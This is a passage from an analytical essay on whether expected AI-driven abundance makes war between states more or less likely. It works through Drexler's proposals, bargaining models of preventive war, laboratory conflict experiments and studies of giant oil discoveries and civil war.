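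This works only if something limits offensive forces. Suppose two states are equally rich, and stopping one dollar's worth of offensive forces takes ten dollars' worth of defensive ones. If both spend their whole military budgets on defence, both are safe. If one secretly moves more than a tenth of its budget into offensive forces, the other's defences are no longer enough. At a hundred to one, a secret programme of just over 1 percent of the budget would be enough. Growth doesn't change these fractions, because a state that is a thousand times richer can also spend a thousand times more on attack. Drexler's defence by numbers therefore needs inspectors who can find small hidden programmes, unless defence is cheap relative to attack.

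The order in which the technologies arrive is another difficulty. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler expects provably secure software first, then methods of selective disclosure, then enormous productive capacity. Overwhelming deployment of verified defences comes last because it depends on the other three. Factories that can build those defences could also build offensive weapons, so rivals may for a time be able to arm very quickly while neither has adequate protection. Having disclosure methods before mass production, as Drexler expects, would make this period less dangerous, provided that rivals have already agreed to use them.

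The late turn to defence that Drexler envisages could take years, or only months in a fast scenario. He acknowledges that a state might attack first if it believed its rival was about to win.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, gives several reasons to doubt that such defences would work. James Fearon, whose bargaining model began this inquiry, writes in his chapter that even very advanced AI is unlikely to provide a near-perfect defence against nuclear weapons. An attacker could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the defender's cities. Concern about American missile defence already seems to have helped lead Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

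Fearon is more hopeful about conventional war. He guesses that AI would favour the defender, because it would improve surveillance and targeting, and attacking forces have to expose themselves by crossing ground. Drexler's case is therefore stronger for land invasion than for nuclear attack, where a country whose defence works 99 percent of the time could still lose a city.

Even an effective shield against nuclear weapons could increase the danger while states were building it. Under nuclear deterrence, each side is safe because it can retaliate against the other's cities. Jervis pointed out that defending cities therefore becomes an offensive measure, since a state that can protect its own cities can attack without fearing retaliation. If one state completed its defences first, its rival would have good reason to see them as preparation for an attack. Drexler calls for coordinated deployment,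 which would have to keep both states' protection roughly equal throughout.

Existing deterrence also suggests that the −100 in Drexler's table may be too pessimistic for nuclear states. Fearon observes that North Korea is quite secure against invasion even though its economy is minuscule compared with those of its adversaries. A nuclear state that fell behind in AI might lose influence and wealth but keep its independence. Misplaced trust would then do less harm, which would make cooperation easier even without new defences or any belief in abundance. Drexler answers in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that deterrence is fragile and can fail catastrophically, whereas effective defence would keep states from coming close to catastrophe. He may well be right that effective defence is the better outcome, but states would first go through a period in which old deterrents are losing their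 force and new defences are unfinished.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

States often resist inspection because it would expose the weaknesses an enemy most wants to find. Drexler's answer is structured transparency, in which rivals agree on exactly what each may learn. Software could redact documents, filter and limit inspectors' queries, or restrict access to certain times. Some searches could require permission from several parties. An AI system could look for signs of forbidden weapons and report only the kinds of findings both sides had agreed to share.

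The post *defense favoured coordination design sketches* similarly proposes that secure AI systems act as intermediaries for information that is now too sensitive to bring to a negotiation. Both states would have to trust the intermediary's software and the hardware it ran on. Drexler accepts that verifying the supply chain seems to require a system that has already been verified, but he thinks states could build up confidence from an imperfect start. Nobody has yet shown that rival powers would trust such a system with their nuclear secrets.

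Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Kreps and colleagues collection that AI is unusually hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often identical in function. An inspector would therefore need intrusive access to both economic and military secrets. They propose instead making military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, with a group of leading states and companies enforcing the standard. Such an agreement would create the distinction that Jervis hoped to find in the weapons themselves.

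Miles Brundage is more optimistic in the same collection. He considers compliance checks feasible for the most advanced systems, though not for the many smaller ones. A chip can perform only so many calculations a second, and the supply of advanced chips is concentrated, so inspectors could account for most of a country's large-scale computing. But he doubts that signals visible from outside could show on their own whether a country was using its computing power for civilian or military purposes. Whether such checks are enough depends on how much harm a state could do with the systems that inspectors miss.

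If permitted and forbidden activities look alike, inspection will also produce false alarms. Suppose an alarm ends the arrangement, leaving both states with 0, and has a 20 percent chance of going off even when both comply. Cooperation is then worth 76 instead of 95, and cheating offers no advantage only if it sets off the alarm at least 24 percent of the time. An alarm that is equally likely to go off whether or not a state cheats would not deter cheating, however sensitive it is.

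Jervis recommended dividing large agreements into small steps so that each side could check the other's conduct before going further and would lose little if the other cheated. Drexler also thinks any realistic path to mutual security must be incremental, but this is hard to reconcile with his condition that leaders judge the whole transformation as a single decision. Leaders could perhaps agree on the whole settlement at the start and carry it out in stages, though they would have to keep the final benefits in mind during years of quarrels about the next stage.

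### Putting pressure on a rival

If one government comes to believe in such an arrangement before the other, Drexler proposes that it press its rival to accept, an approach he calls coercive cooperation. Unlike ordinary coercion, which tries to win a concession, it aims at an arrangement that would leave the rival better off too. He expects most of the pressure to come from the growing dangers of the arms race, with help from ordinary diplomacy. This pressure would also strengthen officials in the rival government who already favoured the change.

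Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish a rival in a way that would also hurt the state carrying it out, so the rival may not believe it. A warning is a statement of what would happen anyway. For example, a state that says it will defend its homeland is giving a warning, and it needs no special effort to be believed.

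A warning can convince a rival that refusing to cooperate will bring a costly arms race instead of an easy victory, but it doesn't remove the rival's fear of disarming while the other side arms. As long as an arms race is better than subordination, a state's best response to a rival that is arming is to arm too. If the race is worse than subordination, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side would back down if it were sure that the other would not. Both then have an incentive to appear unwilling to back down, and they may end up in the arms race.

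Drexler adds that a rival that rejects mutual security, despite understanding that it is feasible, signals possible hostile intent. Jervis gives a good reason to be careful with this inference. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear it. Jervis saw this as a failure to recognize how one's own arms look to others. A government might understand Drexler's plan and still reject it because it distrusts the inspectors. Its rival would have trouble telling that refusal from a hostile one, and if the rival responded by arming faster, it would confirm the distrust that led to the refusal.

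Two governments that both want a settlement may want different ones. Many arrangements would be better for both than an arms race, and each side can press for the version that suits it best. Drexler welcomes pressure in both directions, but Clifton warns that players who commit to incompatible demands can end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Better ways to make commitments credible might not help, because they could also encourage states to make more threats.

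Abundance strengthens the bargaining position of whichever side is more willing to end cooperation. Jervis noted that when cooperation brings large gains, one side can demand more by threatening to end it, as Charles de Gaulle did when he threatened to break up the Common Market and won concessions from France's partners. A government that tells its rival how much it expects to gain from a shared future therefore also reveals how much the rival can demand.

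## When does a richer future make fighting now more attractive?

A state's share of future gains depends on its bargaining position when they arrive. If it expects its rival to be stronger by then, it may prefer to fight while its own chances are still good, which political scientists call preventive war. Such a state fights mostly over future gains, so it has more reason to fight when it expects abundance.

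### A state in decline

Suppose that states A and B have a total of 1 to divide today and R tomorrow. If they fight today, A wins with probability p1, and the winner takes both totals. A loses c from fighting whoever wins, and the war destroys a fraction d of tomorrow's total. If they stay at peace, A will have to settle for a share p2 of tomorrow's total, because B will by then be strong enough to fight for the rest. A values all units within a day equally but gives tomorrow's units a weight D relative to today's. Political scientists call this weight the shadow of the future.

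War is then worth p1 + D × R × p1(1 − d) − c to A. The most B can offer to prevent it is the whole of today's total, so peace is worth at most 1 + D × R × p2. A prefers war even to that offer when

D × R × [p1(1 − d) − p2] > 1 − p1 + c.

The left-hand side is what A gains tomorrow by fighting instead of waiting. The right-hand side is what fighting costs it today.

If p1 is 0.5, p2 is 0.4, D is 0.9 and c is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.7. If war destroys nothing, the left-hand side is 0.09 × R, and war is worthwhile once R exceeds 7.8. If war destroys a tenth of tomorrow's total, R must exceed 15.6. If it destroys a fifth or more, war is not worthwhile, however large R is.

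With no growth, B could buy peace by giving A 39 percent of today's total. With fivefold growth, A would want 75 percent. Beyond 7.8-fold growth, A would want more than B has, because today's resources would be too small to compensate for a loss in a much larger future.

The size of the decline matters too. With the other numbers unchanged, these are the results for different values of p2:

| A's share tomorrow | War pays above this R if it destroys nothing | War pays above this R if it destroys a tenth | War never pays if it destroys at least |
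|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 78 | Never | 2 percent |
| 0.45 | 15.6 | Never | 10 percent |
| 0.40 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 20 percent |
| 0.30 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 40 percent |

The last column shows the proportion of its share that A would lose by waiting. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 is a loss of one-fifth, so A would lose as much from a war that destroyed a fifth of the future as from the decline. A larger R makes war more attractive if the war would destroy less than that, and less attractive if it would destroy more. With thousandfold growth, a war that destroyed 19 percent of the future would be worth 3.8 more to A than peace, or nearly four times everything there is to divide today. A war that destroyed 21 percent would be worth 5.2 less than peace.

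Expected abundance makes a declining state less willing to fight if it thinks war would wreck the economic expansion, and more willing if it thinks it could win without wrecking it. The same government might expect a general war to wreck the expansion but a quick strike, for example on a rival's AI data centres, to leave it intact.

The calculation also depends on A valuing every unit equally. Suppose instead that A's utility is logarithmic, and that after a war the winner gets 90 percent of tomorrow's total and the loser 10 percent. An even chance of winning is then worth as much to A as a guaranteed 30 percent. However much the total grows, A would not fight to keep its share from falling to 40 percent, but it might fight to keep it from falling to 20 percent. Abundance therefore adds to the danger of war mainly when governments value resources almost linearly.

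### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

At R = 10, with no destruction, a small promise would be enough to prevent the war. If B gave A all of today's total and 42 percent of tomorrow's, instead of 40 percent, A would do as well as by fighting, and B would get 5.2 instead of the 4.8 it could expect from war. But nobody will be able to hold B to that promise tomorrow, when it will be strong enough to insist on 60 percent.

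This is Fearon's commitment problem. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out, both states know in advance that the rising state's guarantee will be worthless once it is dominant. They may fight even if neither is greedy today or mistaken about the other, and even if both understand how rich the future will be. Drexler wants rivals to share that understanding, but here sharing it does not prevent war, and it is part of the reason for fighting if war would leave the expansion intact.

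*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) criticises explanations of war that rely entirely on uncertainty. In most such models, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always rather concede it than fight. Powell thinks this gives a strange account of the approach to the Second World War. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident about what he wanted and concluded that it was unwilling to concede that much.

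Powell argues that a large, rapid shift in power causes several kinds of commitment problem. Such shifts explain preventive war, and also pre-emptive war, in which a state strikes because it expects an attack. When striking first brings a big advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. The same mechanism applies when states bargain over something that will affect their future strength, as Israel and Syria did over the Golan Heights in 1967.

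Baliga and Sjöström show the effect of a sudden shift in a model that runs indefinitely. The contested resource yields one unit in every period, and in each period the two sides either agree on a division or fight a final war for all of it. If B's chance of winning rises from b1 to b2 between one period and the next, no series of divisions can keep the peace when

(D × b2 − b1)/(1 − D) > c_A + D × c_B,

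where c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war and D is the weight each gives to the next period. Suppose that each side's cost is 0.2 and that B's chance jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. Peace then breaks down if D is above about 0.90. If B gains the same ten points one at a time over ten periods, sides with a D of 0.9 can keep the peace, because B can compensate A for each small loss out of that period's yield.

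Expected growth makes it harder for peace to survive the jump. If the resource yielded ten units a period from the second period onwards, and war destroyed none of it, peace would break down at any D above about 0.44, so even leaders who care much less about the future would have reason to fight. Technology that brings abundance quickly could be dangerous because it would raise the value of the future and might also shift power too fast for compensation to keep up.

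B might try to borrow against its future wealth to pay A today. Baliga and Sjöström observe that this fails because B could not commit to repaying the lender, just as it could not commit to paying A later.

All of these models assume that a war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise existing accounts of commitment problems for not meeting the historian Geoffrey Blainey's requirement that a theory of why wars start should also explain why they end. If fighting removes the problem only by destroying one of the states, it is hard to explain why most wars end in a settlement between two survivors. Attacking is also less attractive if the war might not settle the dispute. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival recovers from the war and A ends up with 40 percent of tomorrow's total anyway. A's average share after a war is then 45 percent instead of 50.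 The expansion needed to make war pay doubles, from 7.8 to 15.6, and war never pays if it destroys more than about 11 percent of the future.

### Equal rivals in an armed peace

States can have a reason to fight for future gains even when neither is declining. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information*, study rivals that can agree on how to divide today's resources but cannot make a binding agreement to limit arms. Whoever wins a war today enters the next round richer and better armed, so the benefits of winning compound over time. War therefore becomes more likely as the two sides give more weight to the future.

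However, a lasting advantage for the winner means a lasting disadvantage for the loser. Two equally matched sides have the same chance of each, so this part of the effect cancels out on average. War can still be worthwhile for both sides because armed rivals have to keep spending on arms during peace, and a decisive victory ends that spending.

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) examines this in a model with repeated rounds of bargaining over a prize. Suppose the prize is 100 in each round and each side has to spend 30 on arms to hold its position. If they split the prize, each side gets 50 and keeps 20 after paying for arms. If they fight, the winner takes the full prize in every later round and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing. With equal odds of winning, each side can expect an average of 50 in every later round. That is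 30 more than under peace, because neither side spends on arms after the fight.

Fighting also destroys 30 of the prize in the first round, so each side loses an average of 15 if there are no later rounds. With one later round, each side has an average net gain of 15, and with three, 75. In general, fighting is better when the chance of another round exceeds L/(E + L), where L is the amount the war destroys and E is the two sides' combined spending on arms in a round. With these numbers, the threshold is 30/90, or one-third.

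More familiar work on repeated games reaches the opposite conclusion. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats today can expect punishment later, and the longer the game is likely to last, the more that threat deters cheating. Dal Bó (2005) found in experiments that people cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. But a player who eliminates the other has no punishment to fear, and a longer future gives it more time to enjoy the result.

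In this model, a richer future doesn't have quite the same effect as a longer one. If the later prizes grow to 1,000 and arms still cost 30, each side gets 470 a round under peace and an average of 500 a round after a war, across victory and defeat. The gain from fighting is still 30 a round, so larger later prizes don't change the incentive to fight. If the first round's prize grows too, war immediately destroys more of it and settlement becomes easier.

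But rivals with more at stake will probably arm more heavily, as they do in the Tullock contest and in an extension of this model where both sides choose their own arms. If each side's spending grew tenfold with the later prizes, to 300, eliminating the rival would be worth an average of 300 a round to each side, while the loss at the start would still be 15. Expected abundance would then make war much more attractive.

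That result again assumes that war leaves the later prizes intact. If war permanently destroys a fraction of every later prize, it can be worthwhile only when that fraction is smaller than the share of the prize that the two sides together spend on arms. In the example, they spend 60 percent, so even a very destructive war could be worthwhile. Real states spend far less, and McBride and Skaperdas cite an average of around 2.5 percent of national income in 2007. If arms took the same share of a contested total, a war between equals that permanently destroyed 2.5 percent of it would cost more than it saved.

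Powell describes a similar motive, in which a state that has to keep up its forces forever to deter an attack may find it cheaper to try to eliminate the threat. Abundance would make the burden of deterrence trivial if rivals kept their forces at today's size, but not if they spent the same fraction of a much larger income on them.

### Holding out for better terms

A valuable future can also make peaceful agreement slower. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) separates reaching an agreement from enforcing it. When states care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce because each side has more to lose if it collapses. But each side also has more reason to hold out for the terms it prefers, because those terms will apply for a long time.

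Suppose each side loses 1 unit of value for every month of deadlock and gains 10 units more from its own version of the agreement than from the other side's. A side should then hold out for another month if it sees at least a one-in-ten chance that the other will give in during that month. If its own version is worth 100 units more, a one-in-a-hundred chance is enough. By raising the stakes in this way, expected abundance could lengthen negotiations even between governments that don't intend to fight.

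Deadlock may also delay the expansion. A larger prize then means that both sides lose more with each month of deadlock, so they may have no more reason to hold out than before. States that can start building cheap power stations only after they agree on terms are under more pressure to settle than states arguing over wealth that will arrive anyway.

Fearon predicted that costly standoffs would be more common when leaders discount future payoffs relatively little. Tingley (2011) recounts in *The Dark Side of the Future* that Fearon also warned the prediction would be hard to test, because so many things could affect how much a leader values the future. Researchers can set that value in a laboratory by fixing the chance that a game continues.

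### What happens when people play these games

Three teams have run such games with university students, paying them according to their results. If a game has a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, players can expect three more rounds on average. In the two-period model, this makes the future worth three times the present, so D × R is 3. The experiments cover values of D × R from 0 to 3. No laboratory experiment has tested a prize that grows anywhere near as much as Drexler's thousandfold expansion. The three teams varied how long the game was likely to last, or what fighting destroyed, but not how fast the prize grew.

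Experiments in which students play for a few tens of dollars can show whether people who understand the rules notice the incentive to fight over the future and act on it, but not how often governments would. Nobody dies in the laboratory, and players could not lose their own money because the experimenters gave them enough to start with or cancelled enough of their losses. Leaders who would gamble $15 at even odds might be much more cautious when their country is at stake.

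Tingley accepts that political leaders might behave differently but sees no clear reason why a longer future would affect them in the opposite way. However, leaders can change their minds over a career, which an hour-long game can't capture. Tingley cites the political scientist Jack Levy on Otto von Bismarck, who once said that no government expecting war would let its enemy choose the moment. Bismarck grew more cautious with time and said that preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death".

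McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used the same prize, arms and destruction as in the example above, and set the chance of another round at 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In each match, two players chose once between "split" and "flip". If either chose "flip", there was a conflict, which a computer settled at even odds. Most players made 12 choices, each against a different opponent, and a third of all players made 24. The experimenters used neutral words so that talk of war would not influence the players.

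| Chance of another round | Average value of splitting | Average value of a conflict | Players who chose conflict | Matches where both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27 percent | 51 percent |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63 percent | 13 percent |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66 percent | 8 percent |

Players chose conflict much more often in games with some future than in the game with no future, whether they played the longer games first or last. The difference between 0.5 and 0.75 is too small to distinguish from chance, although the advantage of fighting was five times as great at 0.75. About 54 percent of players chose conflict more often in both longer games than in the game with no future. That share was 67 percent among players who could explain afterwards why a longer game favoured conflict and 20 percent among the rest, so the effect probably comes from understanding the game rather than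 from confusion.

Whenever the game was likely enough to continue, the students were choosing between a modest certain payment from peace and a gamble on conflict that paid both players more on average. The rules didn't let them disarm, so they weren't giving up gains they could have shared. The experiment supports the claim that people will take a risk to escape an expensive armed peace, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would fight if peace required little spending on arms.

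Tingley's experiment is closer to the case of a declining state. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a total of 1, and the other either accepted the offer or forced a fight, which reduced each player's payoff by 0.2. The responding player had a 70 percent chance of winning a fight in the first round but only 30 percent from the second round onwards. The winner took the full total in every later round. Tingley assigned 36 students to games with a 30 percent chance of continuing after each round and another 36 to games with a 70 percent chance.

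In the shorter games, the future was worth 0.43 times the first round on average, which is small enough that the proposer could offer the responder enough to prevent a fight. Rational players would agree to give the responder 73 percent in the first round. In the longer games, the future was worth 2.33 times the first round, so a rational responder would reject even an offer of everything in that round. With the same numbers but only two rounds of equal size, the players would have no reason to fight.

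Players went through the whole set of opponents twice. The first time, responders rejected about the same proportion of first-round offers in the shorter games (55 percent) as in the longer ones (54 percent). The second time, they rejected 51 percent in the shorter games and 63 percent in the longer ones, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The difference was clearer when the proposer offered at least 70 percent. Experienced responders rejected 35 percent of these generous offers in the shorter games and 61 percent in the longer ones.

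Behaviour still differed greatly from the theory, which predicts that nobody would fight in the shorter games and everybody would in the longer ones. Proposers in the shorter games offered only 63 percent on average the second time, well below the 73 percent that the responder should have demanded, which probably explains some of the rejections. Tingley also ran the longer game with students in a game theory class, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were nine percentage points more likely to reject an offer, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

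Tingley's game also leaves out the part of the two-period model that determines whether abundance encourages or discourages fighting, because fighting had a fixed cost and did no damage to later rounds. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, the prize returned to full size by the second round. Players who looked further ahead therefore had more to win by fighting and nothing extra to lose.

Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Costs of Conflict* that earlier models treated a fight with fists as no less destructive than one with tanks and missiles. They changed this in an experiment where 108 students at George Mason University competed for a prize of 100 a round, with a 75 percent chance that the game continued after each round. Each player first bought up to five units of arms at 10 each, saw what the other had bought, and then chose to cooperate or fight. Players who cooperated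 divided the prize in proportion to their arms and paid for those arms in every round. If they fought, the same proportions set their odds of winning, and neither player had to pay for arms after that.

In one version of the game, a fight permanently reduced the prize by 10, however many arms the players had bought. In the other, it permanently reduced the prize by 10 for every unit of arms either player had. Players chose conflict 72.4 percent of the time when destruction was fixed and 37.5 percent of the time when it depended on arms. The share of cooperative choices therefore more than doubled, from 27.6 to 62.5 percent. Smith and colleagues write that cooperation increased "by nearly a third", but they mean the difference in percentage points.

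The two versions differed both in whether destruction depended on arms and in how much a fight destroyed. When destruction depended on arms, players bought about three units each, so a typical fight destroyed about 60 percent of every round's prize, compared with 10 percent in the fixed version. With three units each, cooperation was worth 80 to each player over the expected length of the game, while a fight was worth 150 on average in the fixed version and only 50 in the other. The simplest reading is that people fight less when fighting destroys more of the future rewards, as the two-period model implies. Players still chose conflict more than a third of the time when it was usually the worse option.

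When Smith and colleagues tripled the price of arms in the version of their experiment where arms caused the destruction, players bought about two units each instead of three, and conflict rose from 37.5 to 55 percent. Fewer arms made a fight less destructive, while the higher price made an armed peace more expensive. The experimenters also rounded negative earnings up to zero, which may have encouraged some players to gamble when arms were expensive. If the result holds more widely, an abundance of cheap weapons could discourage war between rivals, but only if the weapons would ruin what the two sides were fighting over rather than let the winner take it undamaged.

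## What have expected riches done to conflict in the past?

No government has yet faced a credible prospect of thousandfold growth, so a historical test has to use smaller windfalls. Oil discoveries are probably the closest thing to an experiment, because countries learn of the wealth years before they receive it. Countries can choose how hard to search, but nobody knows in which year a search will succeed, so the timing of the news is close to random. *News Shocks in Open Economies* (Arezki, Ramey and Sheng, 2016) used giant discoveries as this kind of experiment for up to 180 countries between 1970 and 2012, counting a discovery as giant if the field held at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil or the equivalent in gas. Production began four to six years after discovery on average.

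Oil discoveries change how countries spend and borrow long before the oil flows. Investment rises and saving falls soon after a discovery, while GDP doesn't increase for about five years. Norway borrowed so heavily to develop its North Sea fields that its current-account deficit approached 15 percent of GDP in 1977. Economists and political scientists have also used oil discoveries to study whether expected riches change how readily people fight.

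### Giant oilfields and civil war

Lei and Michaels (2011), in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, followed 193 countries from 1946 to 2008, when 65 of them discovered 782 giant oilfields. They compared each country with itself at other times, adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year. Their main measure was whether a country had an internal conflict that killed at least 25 people in a given year, which was true of about 10 percent of country-years. The probability of such a conflict was 5 to 8 percentage points higher four to eight years after a giant discovery.

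Nearly all of the increase came from countries with a violent recent past. In countries that had an internal conflict in the previous ten years, a discovery raised the probability of conflict by 11 to 18 percentage points, above a baseline of 37 to 39 percent. In countries that had a coup or attempted coup in that period, the increase was 11 to 14 points. Lei and Michaels found no significant effect in countries with neither.

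The result held up in most of their checks. Conflict had not risen or fallen unusually in the five years before a discovery, and discoveries did not tend to follow lulls in fighting. Even when they looked only at years in which a country found some oil, giant finds carried a higher risk of conflict than small ones. They also dropped every observation within ten years of an earlier giant find, leaving only discoveries that must have come as a surprise. The effect after four years then became too imprecise to detect, but the effects after six and eight years remained.

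They explain the pattern with a model of a government and an opposition that each decide whether to raise an army. Whoever holds power receives the oil revenue, R, and has to give a share θ of it to the other side. Fighting takes people away from work that pays a wage, w, and μ measures how hard it is to change the government by force. War breaks out when

2R(1 − 2θ)/w > μ.

If w is 1 and μ is 4, a country where the winner takes everything goes to war once R exceeds 2. If the loser gets a quarter, war starts once R exceeds 4, and if the loser gets 45 percent, once it exceeds 20. With an equal split, no windfall is large enough to cause a war, because winning power brings no extra money. R is an amount of revenue, whereas the expansion factor in earlier sections was a ratio, but in both cases a bigger prize is more dangerous the more unequally the winner can divide it.

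Wages matter just as much in the condition. If general prosperity raised w as fast as R, the left-hand side would stay the same and people would be no keener to fight than before. But oil raises R faster than w. Lei and Michaels found that oil discoveries had no significant effect on private consumption, and Arezki and colleagues found that employment fell slightly. The revenue goes largely to whoever controls the state, while the people who might join a rebellion have no better jobs to give up.

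### Why other studies disagree

Cotet and Tsui (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Oil and Conflict*. Countries with more valuable oil reserves have more civil wars, but the association disappeared when they compared each country with itself over time. The Middle East, for example, differed from other regions in many ways before anyone found oil there. Coup attempts were also unrelated to oil wealth. An earlier version of the paper covered more than 100 countries from 1930 to 2003.

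Lei and Michaels also corrected for fixed differences between countries, so that correction can't explain the disagreement. One source of it is that the two pairs of researchers used different measures. Cotet and Tsui concentrated on the onset of war, while Lei and Michaels mainly measured its incidence, which includes every year of fighting. A ten-year war counts as one onset but ten years of incidence, so a windfall that prolonged existing wars would show up mostly in incidence.

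Timing also matters, because Cotet and Tsui looked at conflict in the year of discovery. Lei and Michaels found no effect on onset in that year either, and a significant increase appeared only four years after discovery. They also studied only giant fields, which bring in far more money than ordinary ones. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. A cautious reading is that large finds prolong or revive fighting in countries already prone to it.

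The delay fits poorly with the argument about expectations. In Lei and Michaels's data, oil production had already risen by 25 to 30 percent within two years of a giant discovery, and by 35 to 45 percent within four, so some of the money was arriving by the time conflict increased. The first two or three years should be the best test of whether the prospect of riches is enough to start a war, and there is little sign of extra fighting in them.

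Bell and Wolford (2015), in *Oil Discoveries, Shifting Power, and Civil Conflict*, argue that an oil discovery can raise the risk of civil war before any oil is extracted. In their model, future oil revenue makes the country richer but also strengthens the government against rebels. Like a declining state, the rebels have a reason to fight now, because any bargain they make today will not hold once the government can afford a larger army. Bell and Wolford expect this effect only in poorer countries, where oil money would be large enough to alter the balance of power.

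Lei and Michaels's results give this account mixed support. A delay of four years fits it if rebels need time to organise, or if they wait until they are sure the field will produce. But after allowing for recent conflict, Lei and Michaels found that discoveries were not significantly more dangerous in countries that were poor, had weak institutions or were ethnically divided. Poor countries are also more likely to have fought recently, so this kind of data may not be able to separate the two explanations.

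Oil money can also prevent conflict, because a government can spend it on weapons and on buying off opponents. *A Blessing and a Curse* argues that this should make wars for control of the central government less likely, and that the effect of oil depends on the type of civil war. If a study groups all civil wars together, opposite effects may then cancel out, leaving almost no overall effect in its results.

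### When a shrinking stock becomes worth more

Civil wars are only a rough guide to rivalry between states, which already have armies and can trade with each other instead of fighting. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models a country, A, that needs a resource and a country, S, that has a finite stock of it. In each period A can buy the resource or invade. If A invades, the fraction of the stock it captures increases with its spending on arms, and the war destroys the rest. Neither country can commit to its future actions.

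Whether A becomes more or less tempted to invade as the stock runs down depends on the elasticity of demand, σ, the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1 percent. If σ is 0.5, buyers find the resource hard to do without, and halving the supply quadruples the price and doubles A's total bill. If σ is 2, halving the supply raises the price by only 41 percent, and the bill falls by 29 percent.

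A country that seizes the whole stock of a resource no longer has to pay for it. If demand is inelastic (σ below 1), the saving grows as the resource gets scarcer and eventually exceeds any fixed cost of arming. If demand is elastic, the saving shrinks, and so does the incentive to seize the resource. Acemoglu and colleagues cite short-run estimates of σ for oil between 0.01 and 0.1, and long-run estimates that are higher but still below 1.

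The companies that own the resource can make war more likely. Each sells at the market price and ignores how its sales affect A's incentive to invade. If they expect a war in ten years, they will sell everything before then, since A would take whatever was left. A can foresee this, so it has reason to attack in year nine, which gives the companies reason to sell everything before year nine, and so on back to the present. If demand is inelastic, A can capture enough of the stock, and nothing limits the speed of extraction, war breaks out in the model's first period, however terrible it would be for S.

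S's government might prevent this by taking control of sales and slowing them, so that the resource becomes scarce less quickly. But it must then offer A terms good enough to keep the peace, and A gets better terms if it is well armed. A therefore arms in every period, and S in effect pays for those arms through lower prices. If that becomes too expensive, S may let the war happen, even in some cases where competing companies would have avoided it.

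Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884. The war was over the guano and nitrates of the Atacama desert, which had become valuable after 1840, when people learned how well they fertilized crops. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the proceeds from guano equally, and in 1872 they planned to regulate the industry jointly. The arrangement failed, and after Chile won the war, it drew almost half of its government revenue from nitrates.

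The case only partly fits the model, in which Country A wants the resource for its own consumption. Chile wanted to sell it, and many of the buyers were British farmers. Still, a new technology had made the desert valuable, and nobody had seriously disputed its borders before then. Anyone who expects technical progress to end scarcity therefore needs some confidence that it won't make another mineral or stretch of land just as valuable.

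### What an expected substitute would do

Drexler's South China Sea example depends on a technology that would make oil unnecessary. Acemoglu and colleagues name nuclear power, coal and green energy as possible substitutes for oil. They don't solve their model for a case with such a substitute, but a simple version of that case can be worked out from their equations.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, that each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, and that A could capture the whole stock. Everyone expects a substitute to arrive on a known date, and it will be so cheap that nobody will want the old resource afterwards. The owners then have to sell everything before that date. They will spread their sales so that the price rises by about 11 percent a period, just enough to make them indifferent between selling now and later. The prize for A is the present value of all the payments it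 would avoid by seizing the stock. These are the results, with the prize set at 100 when nobody expects a substitute:

| Substitute expected | Share of stock sold in the first period | Prize today | How the prize changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 percent | 100 | Rises without limit as the stock shrinks |
| In 30 periods | 6 percent | 63 | Rises by about half over 17 periods, then falls to zero |
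| In 10 periods | 13 percent | 17 | Falls from the start |

In one model of resource wars, expecting a substitute for oil in ten periods removes five-sixths of the reason for war today. The expectation makes this year's oil cheaper, because its owners have no reason to save it. This result supports Drexler's argument, though the model was built to explain why resource wars happen.

The effect is much weaker when the substitute is far off. With these numbers, the prize grows until 13 periods before the substitute arrives, whether people expect it in 30 periods or 50. Governments that foresee abundance in the distant future may therefore find the old resource increasingly worth fighting for over a long period. Owners also can't sell faster if wells and pipelines are already working at full capacity. In that case, the price today hardly changes, and only the later part of the prize disappears.

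A false expectation of abundance could be worse than no expectation, because people who expect abundance use up what they have faster. Suppose everyone expects the substitute in ten periods and learns after five that it will never come. Only 43 percent of the stock is left, compared with 77 percent if nobody had expected a substitute, and the prize is more than three-quarters larger than it would have been.

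The model also allows only the buyer to start a war. But a state that depends on oil exports would expect a cheap substitute to reduce its income and power, which could give it a motive for preventive war.

### Oil near borders

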